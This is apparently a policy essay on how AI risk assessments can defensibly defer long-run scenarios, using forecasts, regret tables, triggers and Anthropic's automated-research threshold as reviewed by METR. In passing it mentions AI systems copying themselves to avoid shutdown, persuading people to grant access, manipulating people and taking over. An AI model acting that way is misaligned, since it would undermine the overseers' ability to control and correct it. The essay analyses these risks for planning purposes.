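Every assessment has to stop somewhere, so leaving out the long run is a mistake only if analysts have a poor reason for stopping there or draw conclusions that depend on what they left out.

Analysts who leave out the long run usually argue at least one of five things: that nobody can forecast that far ahead, that terms such as "superintelligence" are too vague to analyse, that distant risks distract people from present harms, that waiting will bring better evidence, or that some policies work whatever happens. All five arguments contain some truth, but most of them justify leaving out less than these analysts suppose.

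### Unreliable forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that catastrophic risks from AI cannot be estimated the way an insurer estimates a driver's risk, by counting accidents among similar drivers, because there are no similar past events to count. They also argue that there is no precise model to calculate from, like the rules a poker player uses to work out the odds. Forecasters are left with personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude. The effects of each policy are also so uncertain that a restriction might increase the danger it was meant to reduce.

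In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp complain of false precision. If an analyst multiplies a 1% chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future people, the result outweighs any present concern, no matter how rough a guess the 1% is.

The patchy record of long-range forecasting supports much of this. But distrust of a forecast is a reason to consider a wider range of outcomes, including extreme ones. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance that AI will be able to do most office work by 2035, and an official thinks there is an even chance that the model is worthless. Without it, she would guess 15%. Her overall estimate is

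0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 15% = 8%

Her distrust has raised her estimate of the extreme outcome's probability to eight times the model's figure. If the model's figure had been 50%, the same distrust would have lowered her estimate to 32.5%. Her estimate stays above zero in both cases.

Saying nothing about the long run also implies a forecast. If a ministry plans ten years of clerical training from today's employment trends, it assumes that little will change and that there will still be clerical jobs in 2036, without giving a probability or any evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor still forecast to some extent, since calling their scenario the median outcome is a claim about probability.

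They make a stronger case for a narrower claim, that a government shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They report that many scholars opposed California's AI safety bill because they thought the state was exceeding its authority. That principle is a good reason to demand stronger evidence for a ban than for a contingency plan, which restricts nobody. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

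### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the concept of superintelligence, which they call "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They doubt that anyone can define intelligence well enough to compare species, let alone measure it on the single scale people often picture, with animals near the bottom, humans higher up and AI eventually far above both.

Narayanan and Kapoor think power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, matters more than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use AI, rather than with people working unaided.

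An AI may be capable of managing a hospital's drug supplies better than the pharmacists, but it gains power only if the hospital lets it order and dispense drugs. People who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can stop very capable systems from gaining power, so they try to ensure that such systems will use it well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent capable systems from gaining too much power. They suggest giving each system only the access it needs, monitoring what it does, and building in automatic shut-offs.

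This distinction is useful, but it doesn't justify leaving advanced AI out of an assessment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capabilities to keep increasing indefinitely, so an analyst who accepts the distinction still has to ask who will give very capable systems power and whether anyone could take it back. A capable system could also gain power that nobody meant to give it, for example by persuading people to grant it access. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that control would be much easier if worries about superhuman persuasion proved unfounded, but experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues have since made those worries harder to dismiss.

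The complaint about vagueness applies to some milestones more than others. Several are now precise enough to test, including the Forecasting Research Institute's version of AGI, METR's time horizons and a model's ability to copy itself and avoid shutdown. But there is no agreed test for superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that people may not know whether AGI exists even after someone has built it.

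A precise definition can also measure the wrong thing. The forecasting website Metaculus has a question about "human-machine intelligence parity" that depends on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave parity a 95% chance by 2040, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that exam results don't show whether AI can replace a professional. An analyst who shares these doubts can drop the word "superintelligence" and ask a more concrete question, such as how many pharmacists a hospital would need if AI could do 90% of their tasks at a fifth of the cost.

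### Do distant risks crowd out present harms?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers, urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday "when AI poses risks today". Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes a more specific accusation. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination and deepfakes. AI executives then began to warn of human extinction. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated their warning and praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, says von der Leyen later pushed to weaken the Act.

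The order of events fits the accusation, but it doesn't show that the warnings caused the change. European leaders also had economic reasons to want lighter rules.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such warnings distract the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much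 they would matter.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The strongest evidence that they distracted people came from the second experiment, where those who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. No such effect appeared in the third and largest experiment, where people in every group thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

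These experiments are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, in which frightening headlines make people care less about bias or job losses. But participants saw the headlines only once, while critics worry about years of coverage. Participants could also raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a legislature with time for one AI bill has to choose. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

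Müller and Spielkamp cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, received more than $600 million. Neither figure shows what the donors would otherwise have funded. If that was pandemic prevention, for instance, the donations took no money from work on algorithmic bias.

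There is more direct evidence about lawmakers. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read all 18 reports that AI committees in US states had published, and compared the risks they mentioned with those in a database of research on AI risk:

| Risk | Share of research publications | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 70% | 61% |
| Worse performance for some groups of people | 17% | 50% |
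| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% |

If either kind of risk crowded out the other in these reports, present harms crowded out distant ones. But counting mentions doesn't show how committees spent their time, and American states may differ from the European Commission.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, add that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks. They find little support for the distraction argument, but accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which benefits if people reject the distraction argument. AlgorithmWatch, which works on present harms, benefits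 if they accept it.

Even if distant risks do take money and attention from present harms, that might justify giving the long run two pages of an assessment rather than fifty, but not leaving it out entirely, which treats it as irrelevant.

### What waiting is worth

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025) uses an idea from finance to argue against passing AI laws too soon. A company with a "real option" has the right, but not the obligation, to invest, so it can wait until it knows more. A regulator can likewise act now or keep its authority for later. Rinehart adds that AI would still be governed in the meantime, because more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already apply to it.

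A simple example shows why waiting can pay. Suppose a rule would cost society $20 billion, and there is a 30% chance that the AI systems it covers are dangerous. If they are, they will do $100 billion of harm, all of which the rule would prevent if it took effect today. In a year, the government will know whether they are dangerous. By then, dangerous systems would have done $10 billion of harm, and the rule could still prevent the rest. The expected costs, in billions of dollars, are:

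- impose the rule now: 20
- never impose it: 0.30 × 100 = 30
- wait, then impose it only if the systems are dangerous: 0.30 × (20 + 10) = 9

Waiting is the best choice because there is a 70% chance that the government will never have to pay for the rule.

This assumes that waiting brings a clear answer. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives a formula for a climate version of the problem, in which a planner decides how far to cut emissions without knowing how strongly the climate will respond:

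saving from waiting = (α² ÷ 4θ) × (variance before the evidence − variance after it)

Here α measures the damage from warming, θ measures the cost of cutting emissions, and the variance measures uncertainty about the climate's response. If the planner is as uncertain after seeing the evidence as before, the saving is zero.

Waiting alone may not produce the evidence. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by waiting from learning by using a technology more widely. Wider use can make a dangerous technology impossible to withdraw. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) finds that faster adoption is generally favoured if regulators learn about harms mainly from real use, especially if adoption is reversible. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) suggests that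 regulators could require a limited trial for some systems, then use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw them.

An analyst who defers a question "until the evidence improves" should say who will produce that evidence. Bommasani (2025) argues in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, should bring scientists together to seek agreement, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does.

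Even when good evidence is on its way, waiting is a mistake if too much of the harm comes first and nobody can undo it. In the example, acting now becomes the better choice once the harm in the first year exceeds about $47 billion:

0.30 × (20 + 47) ≈ 20

Human extinction is the most extreme irreversible harm, but less extreme harms can be irreversible too. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can't recall the copies if the model turns out to help people make weapons.

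Regulation can be hard to reverse too, so a fair calculation has to count the lasting harms of acting as well as those of waiting. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that licensing AI models could permanently expand government power. They also mention the US government's restrictions on encryption software, which court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back.

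Waiting also fails if preparation takes longer than the warning allows. Suppose the clear answer will come in three years rather than one, and a government needs three years to train inspectors and develop tests. As before, dangerous systems will have done $10 billion of harm by the time the answer comes, but now they do the remaining $90 billion in the following year. A government that starts preparing only when it knows the answer will be too late, and its expected cost is $30 billion, as if it had never planned to act. If it spends $2 billion on preparation today, it can have the rule ready in time, and its expected cost is

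2 + 0.30 × (20 + 10) = $11 billion

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI recommend this kind of preparation in their essay *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation in the short term while building the ability to regulate far more advanced AI. This preserves the freedom that Rinehart values and makes governments more likely to be able to use it, because a regulator without trained staff may have the legal right to act later but be unable to.

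Some people expect many chances to intervene. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of an all-powerful, malevolent computer is "don't build one". Others point out that AI would depend on people for electricity and chips, and that people could refuse to give it weapons or switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues find intervening before superintelligence more promising than intervening afterwards, because a superintelligence might manipulate people or acquire resources without their help. An analyst who relies on later intervention should therefore say who would intervene and when.

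### Policies for any future

A hospital that keeps backups and repairs its software quickly is better protected whether the attacker is a teenager, a foreign state or an AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor call the ability to deal with harm "resilience" and recommend it as the main approach to catastrophic risks from AI. If resilience worked equally well in every future, an analyst could recommend it without deciding which future to expect.

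They claim this for most of their proposals, but not all. They expect technical expertise in government, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers to help whatever happens. They warn that others, such as releasing powerful models openly, would help if AI remains a normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control. The case for restricting who can build powerful AI is roughly the reverse:

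| Policy | If AI remains a normal technology | If superintelligence is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency rules, whistleblower protection, experts in government | Helps | Helps |
| Better defences for hospitals, power grids and DNA suppliers | Helps | Helps against human attackers and weaker AI, but a superintelligence might overcome them |
| Open release of powerful models | Helps by spreading power and defensive tools | May make AI harder to control |
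| Strict limits on who can build powerful AI | Does harm by concentrating power and relying on a single defence | May be necessary, according to people who fear superintelligence |

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the last entry. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable AI is already widespread, that training costs keep falling, and that one leaked model could undo years of restrictions. They also fear that centralised safety measures would increase the danger by leading companies to give AI systems more autonomy and access to data. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they estimate that restrictions can delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most. That delay hardly matters if superintelligence is decades away, but it could be a large part of the time left to prepare if superintelligence might arrive in 2027.

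Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing the riskier resilience policies cautiously, while being ready to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. To be ready, a government needs people watching for signs of change, so it can't ignore the long run completely.

Resilience also protects people only if someone pays for it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has done little to build it, partly because the work requires many agencies to cooperate, while the president can act alone to restrict a few companies. An analyst who leaves out extreme scenarios because they expect society to be resilient should check whether the hospitals and power grids in those scenarios have the necessary defences.

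### What the forecasts of 2026 change

A ten-year assessment written today has to cover the period to 2036. Lifland and colleagues think top-expert-dominating AI may well arrive before 2028, and even the forecasts of the Forecasting Research Institute's more cautious panel imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Anyone who takes either forecast seriously can no longer leave out very advanced AI on the grounds that it is decades away. Sarma and colleagues treat the possibility of AGI within one to four years as a reason for urgency, since there may be little time to prepare.

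Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reaches a similar conclusion although he is sympathetic to the sceptics. He notes that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled every three to four months since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments are inconclusive and show at most that change will be slower and smaller than enthusiasts expect. He therefore thinks the chance that the enthusiasts are right should "weigh heavily on collective decision making".

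Some sceptics reply that people are changing their minds too quickly. Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's ideas surged in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. The pair found this strange, and wondered how good someone's evidence had been if one product could change their view of the future. This criticism obviously applies to Kokotajlo and Lifland, who have repeatedly changed their forecast dates. Williams also accepts that predictions of extraordinary change need strong evidence, because such changes are rare.

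Caution of this kind should lower the probability, but it doesn't justify leaving the question out. Suppose a sceptic put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 2% at the start of 2026, and thinks the year's evidence is five times as likely if AGI is that close as if it isn't. The odds rise from 2:98 to 10:98, which is a probability of about 9%. If the evidence is only twice as likely, the probability is about 4%. A ministry would normally at least mention a 4% chance of something that could overturn its plans.

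The sceptics have a better answer for some subjects. If AI takes decades to spread through the economy, a superhuman system in 2028 might change few jobs by 2031. A report on employment could reasonably leave such systems out, provided it makes this assumption clear. A report on cyberattacks can't use the same defence, because slow diffusion through the economy doesn't hold attackers back.

### A test for deferral

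These arguments suggest three requirements for a defensible deferral:

- The author states the boundary, as a date or a level of capability, and gives a reason for it.
- The conclusions don't depend on what the author left out.
- The author names a date or an event that will reopen the question.

The second requirement is usually the hardest to meet. One way to check it is to add the missing possibility to each recommendation. "Hire AI experts into the health ministry, even if AI can read every scan better than a radiologist by 2032" still makes sense. "Build three new schools of radiology" needs a further argument once the same clause is added.

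Daron Acemoglu's ten-year estimate of AI's effect on US productivity easily meets the first requirement, because he states what he left out and why.

Whether Acemoglu meets the second requirement depends on how people use his figure. It holds up as a calculation from his assumptions about tasks and costs. But if a finance minister takes it as a forecast of productivity in 2034, its accuracy depends heavily on AI's effects on science, which he left out. As for the third, the obvious time to reopen the question is when an assumption looks doubtful. In 2024 he had reason to expect no large scientific advances from AI within ten years. After this year's mathematical proofs and METR's findings about AI research, anyone who uses his figure should reconsider that assumption.

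The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does better. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, it concludes that societies will need several layers of safeguards whether progress slows, plateaus or accelerates before 2030. But the report doesn't establish that these safeguards would be sufficient, so a government couldn't take its conclusion as assurance that they would work even in the fastest scenario.

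The project also revisits the question on a fixed schedule, but this is a weak safeguard when evidence arrives as quickly as it did this autumn. The project could also commit to publishing an update whenever independent evaluators find that AI has sharply accelerated AI research.

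## How to plan when forecasts disagree

A disagreement between forecasters matters to a decision only if the decision-maker would choose differently depending on whom they believed. It's worth checking this before trying to work out who is right, because rival forecasts often support the same choice.

### Finding the break-even probability

According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Suppose such an explosion would cost an unprepared government 20 units, and that some measure would prevent the whole loss. (These costs, like those in the later examples, are invented for illustration.) The measure is worth buying if

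chance of an explosion × 20 > cost of the measure

A measure that costs 1 is therefore worth taking if the chance is above 5%, and one that costs 8 is worth taking only if the chance is above 40%.

| Cost of the measure | Break-even chance | Expected gain at 20% (Erdil) | Expected gain at 50% (Kokotajlo, at the least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3 | 9 |
| 8 | 40% | −4 | 2 |

Both men should buy the cheap measure, but only Kokotajlo should buy the expensive one. At these odds, they disagree only about measures that cost between 4 and 10 units, so a government considering a measure outside that range doesn't need to know which of them is right.

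Few measures work perfectly. If a measure prevents half of the loss, the break-even chances double, to 10% for the cheap measure and 80% for the expensive one. Erdil said "10-20%" in the conversation, so at the bottom of his range he would now be indifferent about taking the cheap measure. Kokotajlo's "above 50%" would justify the expensive measure only if he meant more than 80%.

Forecasters may also disagree about the size of the loss. Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how well very powerful AI would treat people, so they might not both accept the figure of 20. But their recommendations still fit the pattern. Both want a workable plan and less hostility towards China, in case a treaty is needed. They disagree about slowing AI development, which would be a far greater sacrifice.

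### Scenario planning

Unlike the break-even calculation, scenario planning doesn't need a probability. Planners write a few consistent stories about the future that differ in things the planners can't control, then ask how their plans would fare in each. The method became famous in the 1970s because planners at the oil company Shell had considered a sharp rise in oil prices before the crisis of 1973.

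A justice ministry considering hiring 500 judges might write three scenarios for 2035. In the first, AI levels off and the courts are about as busy as today. In the second, cheap AI lawyers triple the number of lawsuits. In the third, lawsuits also triple, but AI can draft reliable judgments. The ministry would badly need the new judges only in the second. Putting all case files into a searchable system would help in all three, so the ministry could start on that now and hire judges in stages.

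Sarma and colleagues advise planners to choose scenarios that are plausible, would matter a lot, and lack adequate preparation. They warn against planning only for comfortable futures that seem likely, and add that tools built for a hard scenario often work in easier ones too.

### Robust decision making

With three stories, a planner can easily miss the combination of events that would ruin a plan. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out a more systematic method for long-term policy, now known as robust decision making. They designed it for deep uncertainty, in which people can't agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Analysts usually settle on a forecast and then look for the best policy. Lempert and his colleagues start with the policies and look for the futures in which each would fail:

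1. List the options, including those that opponents favour.
2. Use a computer model to run every option through hundreds or thousands of futures. For AI, these might vary the year in which AI takes over AI research, how fast firms adopt it, and how well safeguards work.
3. Find the conditions under which each option does badly. A retraining scheme might fail whenever firms replace workers in less than three years, almost regardless of everything else.
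4. Revise the options to deal with those conditions, then run them again.

Planners can compare options by their regret, which is how much worse an option does in a given future than the best option for that future. A robust policy has fairly low regret across many futures, even if it is rarely the best.

The example table compares three policies across three futures. "Prepare" means hiring experts, testing AI systems and drafting emergency rules. It costs 1 unit and prevents most of the harm if progress is steady, but only half if it is explosive. "Restrict now" costs 8 units and prevents all the harm. Each cell gives the total cost, with the regret in brackets.

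| Policy | AI levels off | Steady progress | Explosion before 2029 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 0 (0) | 5 (3) | 20 (12) | 12 |
| Prepare | 1 (1) | 2 (0) | 11 (3) | 3 |
| Restrict now | 8 (8) | 8 (6) | 8 (0) | 8 |

Preparing is the best policy in only one of the three futures, but it is never more than 3 units worse than the best.

If the other two futures are equally likely, the chance of an explosion must be above about 68% for restricting now to have a lower expected cost than preparing. In the earlier example, the threshold for a measure with the same price was 40%, because the only alternative was to do nothing. Leaving out a cheaper alternative makes an expensive policy look better than it should.

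The last step is to revise the plan. Preparing has its largest regret in an explosion, so the government might prepare now and impose restrictions only if it sees an explosion coming. If the warning arrives in time, the total loss in the explosion is 1 + 8 = 9, and the largest regret falls from 3 to 1. If the government restricts AI only after the damage is done, the loss is 1 + 10 + 8 = 19 and the regret is 11, almost as high as if it had carried on as before. A false alarm would also lead to a high regret, of 9, if AI levels off.

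Lempert and his colleagues likewise favoured policies that adapt as evidence comes in. But the example shows how much such a policy depends on the quality of the warning.

### Which policies depend on dates

In RAND's 2026 advice to governments, Sarma and colleagues use similar reasoning and suggest sorting policies by how much they depend on when advanced AI arrives. Expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international cooperation are useful whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety rules in the near term make sense mainly if it comes early, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it comes late. Officials who choose a policy that depends on timing should state the arrival date they are assuming.

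People with very different forecasts can agree on many of the policies that would be useful whichever forecast is right. In their joint statement for Asterisk, the *AI 2027* team and their opponents also supported legal protection for independent safety researchers, and wanted developers to publish their reasons for believing their systems are safe.

A government has to prepare some policies before it knows whether it will need them. It can wait for signs of job losses before it expands unemployment insurance or retraining, but Sarma and colleagues point out that creating the schemes takes years of legislative and administrative work. For security measures, they recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability would be much worse than testing for it too early.

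The conditional forecasts they ask for can also settle some decisions. Suppose a treaty would cut anyone's estimate of the chance of an explosion by a quarter. Erdil's estimate would fall from 20% to 15%, and a 50% estimate to 37.5%. If an explosion would mean a loss of 20 units, the treaty would be worth 1 unit to Erdil and 2.5 to someone at 50%. An official who knows that the treaty's drawbacks amount to half a unit can sign it without deciding which estimate is right.

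### Choosing a trigger

A trigger is an observable event, fixed in advance, that obliges a decision-maker to act or reopen a question. Sarma and colleagues give two examples: AI completing, without human help, software projects that last several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. They think either event should make planners revise any assumption that advanced AI is far off.

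However, they advise against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and topped benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, and no single result changed policy dramatically. The right threshold is hard to choose in advance, people dispute its significance when AI crosses it, and the best response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. If the government instead commits only to reopening the question within a month, say, it avoids most of these problems.

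Even so, someone has to be able to tell when the event has happened. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but didn't have enough hard tasks ready to find the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, relying partly on trends and on a small amount of information from Anthropic. The tests couldn't measure abilities beyond about the level where the trigger was meant to apply, so the conclusion depended on judgement.

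The 50% trigger has a different problem, which is that the share of research automated depends on how it is measured. Suppose a laboratory's research consists of 100 kinds of task, and AI takes over 60 routine ones that used to fill 20% of the staff's time. AI has then automated 60% of the research by number of tasks, which is enough to fire the trigger, but only 20% by hours of work. Anyone who adopts this trigger has to choose the measure in advance, or each side will choose the one that suits it.

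### What happened to Anthropic's threshold

The clearest test of a trigger so far comes from a company's own rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that automates research. One way to meet it is for models to be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, for which Anthropic requires all of the following:

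- It observes or expects progress at twice both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
- The doubling could plausibly be due in large part to automation, not to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years' worth of progress in one. If a normal year multiplies "effective" computing power by 9, through more chips and better software, a year at the doubled rate multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81. Reaching that rate takes much more than researchers working twice as fast.

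In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic admitted it was less sure of this than before, as SiliconANGLE noted. METR, which had access to a private version of the report, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026). But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

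#### A vague threshold

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description than "less than two". Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress accurately enough to tell 1.97 from 2, and METR's later estimates of the acceleration varied by much more than 0.03.

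The answer also depends on the period chosen for comparison. Anthropic's progress was fairly slow for a time before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. Honest people could also disagree about the cause because of terms such as "plausibly" and "in large part". Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will decide whether AI has crossed a threshold.

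One remedy is to set the trigger below the level that matters. Suppose errors in measuring the pace are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the true figure is 2, a trigger set at 2 will fail to fire half the time. A trigger set at 1.5 will fire about 95% of the time, but it will also fire about 25% of the time when the true figure is only 1.3. That many false alarms would be tolerable if the trigger only called for an independent review, but not if it shut down a laboratory.

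#### Private evidence

The public report gave a firmer conclusion than the evidence supported, and its readers could not have known how close the August figure was to 2. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

An earlier assessment had even less evidence behind it. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of the scale on most of the company's autonomy tests, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the company was relying mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

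METR's access shows that an outsider can check such claims, but the arrangement was voluntary and Anthropic could decline individual requests. Sarma and colleagues want laboratories to measure the automation of research in a standard way so that they can share the results. Mowshowitz goes further and supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. A government that uses a company's figures to trigger action needs some legal right to see them, even if it keeps them secret.

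#### A late warning

METR published its review 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. If the pace of progress had doubled, those 16 weeks brought as much improvement as 32 weeks used to. Cotra recounts that by then Anthropic had stated in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She read METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

The time needed to respond includes confirming the evidence, deciding what to do and preparing to do it. Suppose a dangerous system would follow 12 months after the threshold. If confirming takes four months, deciding takes three and training inspectors takes nine, the response will be four months late. Training the inspectors beforehand would cut the total to seven months. A trigger for AI research needs particularly early preparation, because the acceleration it is meant to detect also shortens the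 time left to respond.

#### What crossing the threshold would require

Even a trigger that works perfectly can achieve little if it doesn't oblige anyone to do much. For this threshold, Anthropic plans ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development, and risk reports that at least one outside party reviews. It also recommends that developers across the industry be able to show that even the most capable states couldn't misuse or steal their models to cause a catastrophe. But it says it can't commit to meeting that standard alone, because less careful competitors might move ahead.

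Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects a company to change or get round its threshold if a model crosses it without seeming dangerous, and to act if a model is obviously risky but hasn't technically crossed it. If he is right, the threshold has little effect in either case. He would like companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count. A government could make that more likely by giving the decision to someone who doesn't profit from the model.

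### Objections to planning this way

A detailed story can seem more likely than it is. In an experiment from the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was, and another group how likely the same break was together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, although adding a condition cannot make an event more likely. If a scenario for AI needs five developments, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of the whole scenario is only about 33%.

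Planners can reduce this danger by using a scenario to look for weaknesses in a plan, not as evidence of what will happen. Running thousands of combinations through a model also helps, because no single combination becomes a memorable story. Leaving out scenarios doesn't remove the bias, because people then tend to plan for the future they find easiest to picture, which usually looks like the present.

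Another objection is that choosing which futures to consider implicitly assigns them probabilities. Leaving a future out treats its probability as zero, and judging a policy by its largest regret gives an unlikely future as much influence as a likely one. Suppose someone adds to the regret table a catastrophe that would cause a loss of 100 units under present policy, 51 with preparation and 8 with restrictions. The largest regret for preparation rises to 43, while the figure for restrictions is still 8. The choice therefore switches from preparation to restrictions, even though nobody has given evidence that the catastrophe is likely.

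This objection is correct, and it is a good reason not to choose a plan by its largest regret alone. But planners can calculate how likely the catastrophe would have to be for restricting now to be the better choice. Suppose that, if the catastrophe doesn't happen, there is a 20% chance of the original explosion and a 40% chance of each of the other futures. Restricting now then has a lower expected loss than preparing if the catastrophe's chance is above about 10%. People can argue about whether 10% is reasonable, which they couldn't do while the assumption was hidden in the choice of columns. Letting opponents add their own futures also helps.

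The most practical objection is that preparing for everything costs money. Sarma and colleagues note that rules written too early can favour large companies over small ones, hold back open-source developers, and discourage research without anyone noticing the loss. They also acknowledge that a large enough imagined disaster can justify almost any precaution. If the loss in the first example were 2,000 units instead of 20, the measure costing 8 would pay for itself even if the probability of that loss were just 0.4%.

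Nobody has to buy every measure that would be worthwhile by itself, because several measures may prevent the same harm. Suppose each costs 1 unit and prevents half of whatever loss remains. The loss in an explosion falls from 20 to 10, then 5, then 2.5:

| Measure | Loss it prevents | Value at a 20% chance | Value at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Second | 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
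| Third | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 |
| Fourth | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.63 |

Someone who shares Erdil's estimate should stop after one or two measures, and someone whose estimate is 50% should stop after three. Both should agree on the first measure, so they can start on it while they argue about the others.
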